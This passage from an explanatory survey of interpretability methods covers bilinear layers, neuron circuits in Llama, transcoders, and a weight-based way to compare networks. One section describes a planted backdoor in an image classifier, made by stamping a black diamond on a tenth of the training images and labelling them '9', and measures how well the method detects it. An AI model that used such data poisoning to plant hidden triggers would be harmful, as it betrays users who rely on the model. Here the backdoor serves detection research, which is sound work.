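Fine-tuning can also make an existing model bilinear. The adjustable Swish function, $x\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(\beta x)$, is SiLU at $\beta = 1$ and the linear function $x/2$ at $\beta = 0$. Pearce and colleagues took TinyLlama, a SwiGLU model with 1.1 billion parameters, lowered $\beta$ from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens, and then trained it on another 280 million. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that kept SwiGLU and received the same extra training, or about 5% higher perplexity. The gap was still shrinking when training stopped. The 400 million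 tokens equal about 0.013% of TinyLlama's original training data, so conversion appears to need far less training than starting from scratch.

### Comparing whole networks by their weights

Polynomial networks also make it possible to check whether two networks compute the same function. Comparing their weights directly does not work, because different weights can compute the same function. For example, the matrices $wv^\top$ for a neuron that computes $x_1 \cdot x_2$ and one that computes $x_2 \cdot x_1$ have a cosine similarity of 0. Averaging each matrix with its transpose raises the similarity to 1.

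Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, extended this idea to networks with several layers. Their measure equals the similarity of two networks' outputs averaged over random Gaussian inputs, but they calculate it from the weights, one layer at a time, which avoids writing out the full polynomial.

They tested it on a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a network misbehave. During training on photographs of house numbers, they stamped a small black diamond on a tenth of the images and labelled those images "9". The network learned to label images with the diamond "9" 96% of the time, while its accuracy on normal images stayed at 81%. The table shows how clearly each measure separated versions of the network saved before and after the backdoor, with zero meaning no separation.

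| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on normal images | 0.09 |
| Direct comparison of weights | 0.15 |
| New measure, whole network | 0.24 |
| New measure, output for "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

The last measure works best but requires knowing the trigger. The new measure pointed to the affected digit without any images, but it does not reveal the trigger. It also compares two networks, so an auditor would need a clean earlier version. The network had one layer, and the largest model in the study was a two-layer attention-only transformer. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that the method excludes most state-of-the-art architectures.

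### Circuits among ordinary neurons

The case for redesign depends on ordinary MLP layers being too tangled to analyse well. The strongest evidence against this is the small neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement. Their main model, Llama 3.1 8B, uses SwiGLU and has about 459,000 MLP neurons. They also tested Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Their baselines were published sparse autoencoders for both families, including some for Llama with dictionaries eight times as wide as the layer's output.

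Some of the test sentences put another noun between the subject and the verb, such as "The secretaries near the cars have". One test checked whether a circuit could reproduce the model's preference for the right verb. The other checked whether replacing the activations of the circuit's neurons with their averages removed that preference. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 did nearly perfectly on both tests.

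The neuron circuits were as small as those built from autoencoder features only when the researchers chose the neurons with RelP instead of an older method, integrated gradients, which averages gradients at points between two inputs. RelP holds SiLU's sigmoid factor fixed at its value for each input, which makes the gated layer bilinear for that input alone.

RelP then multiplies each input by its gradient to estimate that input's contribution to the output. For the product $x_1x_2$ at $(3,2)$, this gives $3\times2 + 2\times3 = 12$, twice the output of 6, so RelP halves the gradient at every product of this kind. This gives an ordinary model some of the simplicity of a bilinear one, but researchers must repeat the calculation for each input, whereas $Q$ stays the same.

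Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The program selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Steering any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. Across 50 such questions, adjusting one "say a capital" neuron usually made the model name the state instead of its capital.

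### A small circuit is not a set of readable neurons

A neuron in a small circuit can still be polysemantic, because the test covers only one task. Suppose a neuron responds to both plural nouns and chess notation. If the test contains only sentences about parents and secretaries, chess notation never appears, and the neuron seems to respond only to plural nouns.

The Dallas circuit contains milder examples. The description of one neuron in its "Dallas" group is mainly about Houston, and the description of one that helps produce "Austin" is about words ending in "un". Gating gives a neuron another way to have a second meaning. A ReLU neuron's output is never negative, but a gated neuron's output can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and different inputs can trigger each. In the blinded study of SoLU, people could quickly explain only about a third of ordinary neurons.

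Small sets of neurons can also have many connections. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to recover over 80% of the behaviour on the agreement task, while the circuit for closing strings in OpenAI's weight-sparse model had nine edges. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that the field needs better ways to group and describe them.

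### Transcoders

Another way to keep the original architecture is to train a readable imitation of each MLP layer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, did this with transcoders. Because a transcoder predicts the MLP layer's output from its input, it can replace the computation itself, which a sparse autoencoder cannot. It is a much wider ReLU layer with few active neurons:

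$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises $\lVert\mathrm{MLP}(x)-\mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i(x)$, which rewards both accuracy and sparsity.

The benefit comes when transcoders replace the MLP layers throughout a model. Let $d_i$ be the direction that feature $i$ writes and $e_j$ the direction that feature $j$ in a later layer reads. The direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ is

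$$z_i(x)\,(d_i\cdot e_j)$$

The second factor does not depend on the text. If it is 0.5, feature $i$ adds 2 to feature $j$'s input when feature $i$ has strength 4, and nothing when feature $i$ is inactive. Dunefsky and colleagues applied the same calculation to token vectors and found that the tokens that most activate one feature in GPT-2 Small include "owsky" and "kowski", so they could guess from the weights that it detects Polish surnames.

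Researchers have trained transcoders for models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In a blind comparison on a 410-million-parameter model, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 from a sparse autoencoder. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the result suggests that imitating a layer's computation does not make the features harder to interpret.

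### Redesign or later analysis

Transcoders and neuron circuits work on models that companies have already trained, and the original model keeps all its capability. A new architecture is useful only if developers adopt it. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, identifies this as the practical obstacle to bilinear layers, since gated layers remain the default and a bilinear model has to be trained from scratch. The TinyLlama conversion suggests that training from scratch may not always be necessary, but a company would still have to accept a somewhat worse model or pay for more training.

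Supporters of redesign reply that later analysis takes fewer resources because it produces only an approximation. A transcoder learns from a sample of text and may fail on unusual inputs, such as those that trigger a backdoor. It can also predict a layer's output well while computing it differently from the layer. Korznikov and colleagues found signs of this when their transcoder only partly recovered the known units of a sparse layer. A bilinear layer's eigenvectors, by contrast, reproduce its computation exactly on every input. Pearce and colleagues suggest that researchers might therefore be able to prove limits on what the parts of a layer outside a known circuit can do.

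The reply is convincing for a single layer but much less so for a whole language model, where Pearce and colleagues still relied on sparse autoencoders to choose the outputs. The autoencoders' learned dictionaries reintroduced the approximation that had been removed from the layer. Neuron circuits avoid this problem because they use the model's own units and have no reconstruction error. Arora and colleagues add that learned dictionaries are awkward to use during training because they have to change as the model does. Bilinear layers and ordinary neurons both have an advantage over transcoders during training.

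Whether worse scaling is acceptable also depends on what the model is for. Riggs doubts that anyone would deploy a polynomial network as a frontier model if it scaled much worse, say by 50%, but argues that it could still be worthwhile for narrow tasks such as driving, where reliability matters more than general ability. People would need to understand the network well enough to vouch for its reliability, and so far researchers have explained only individual layers and selected circuits.
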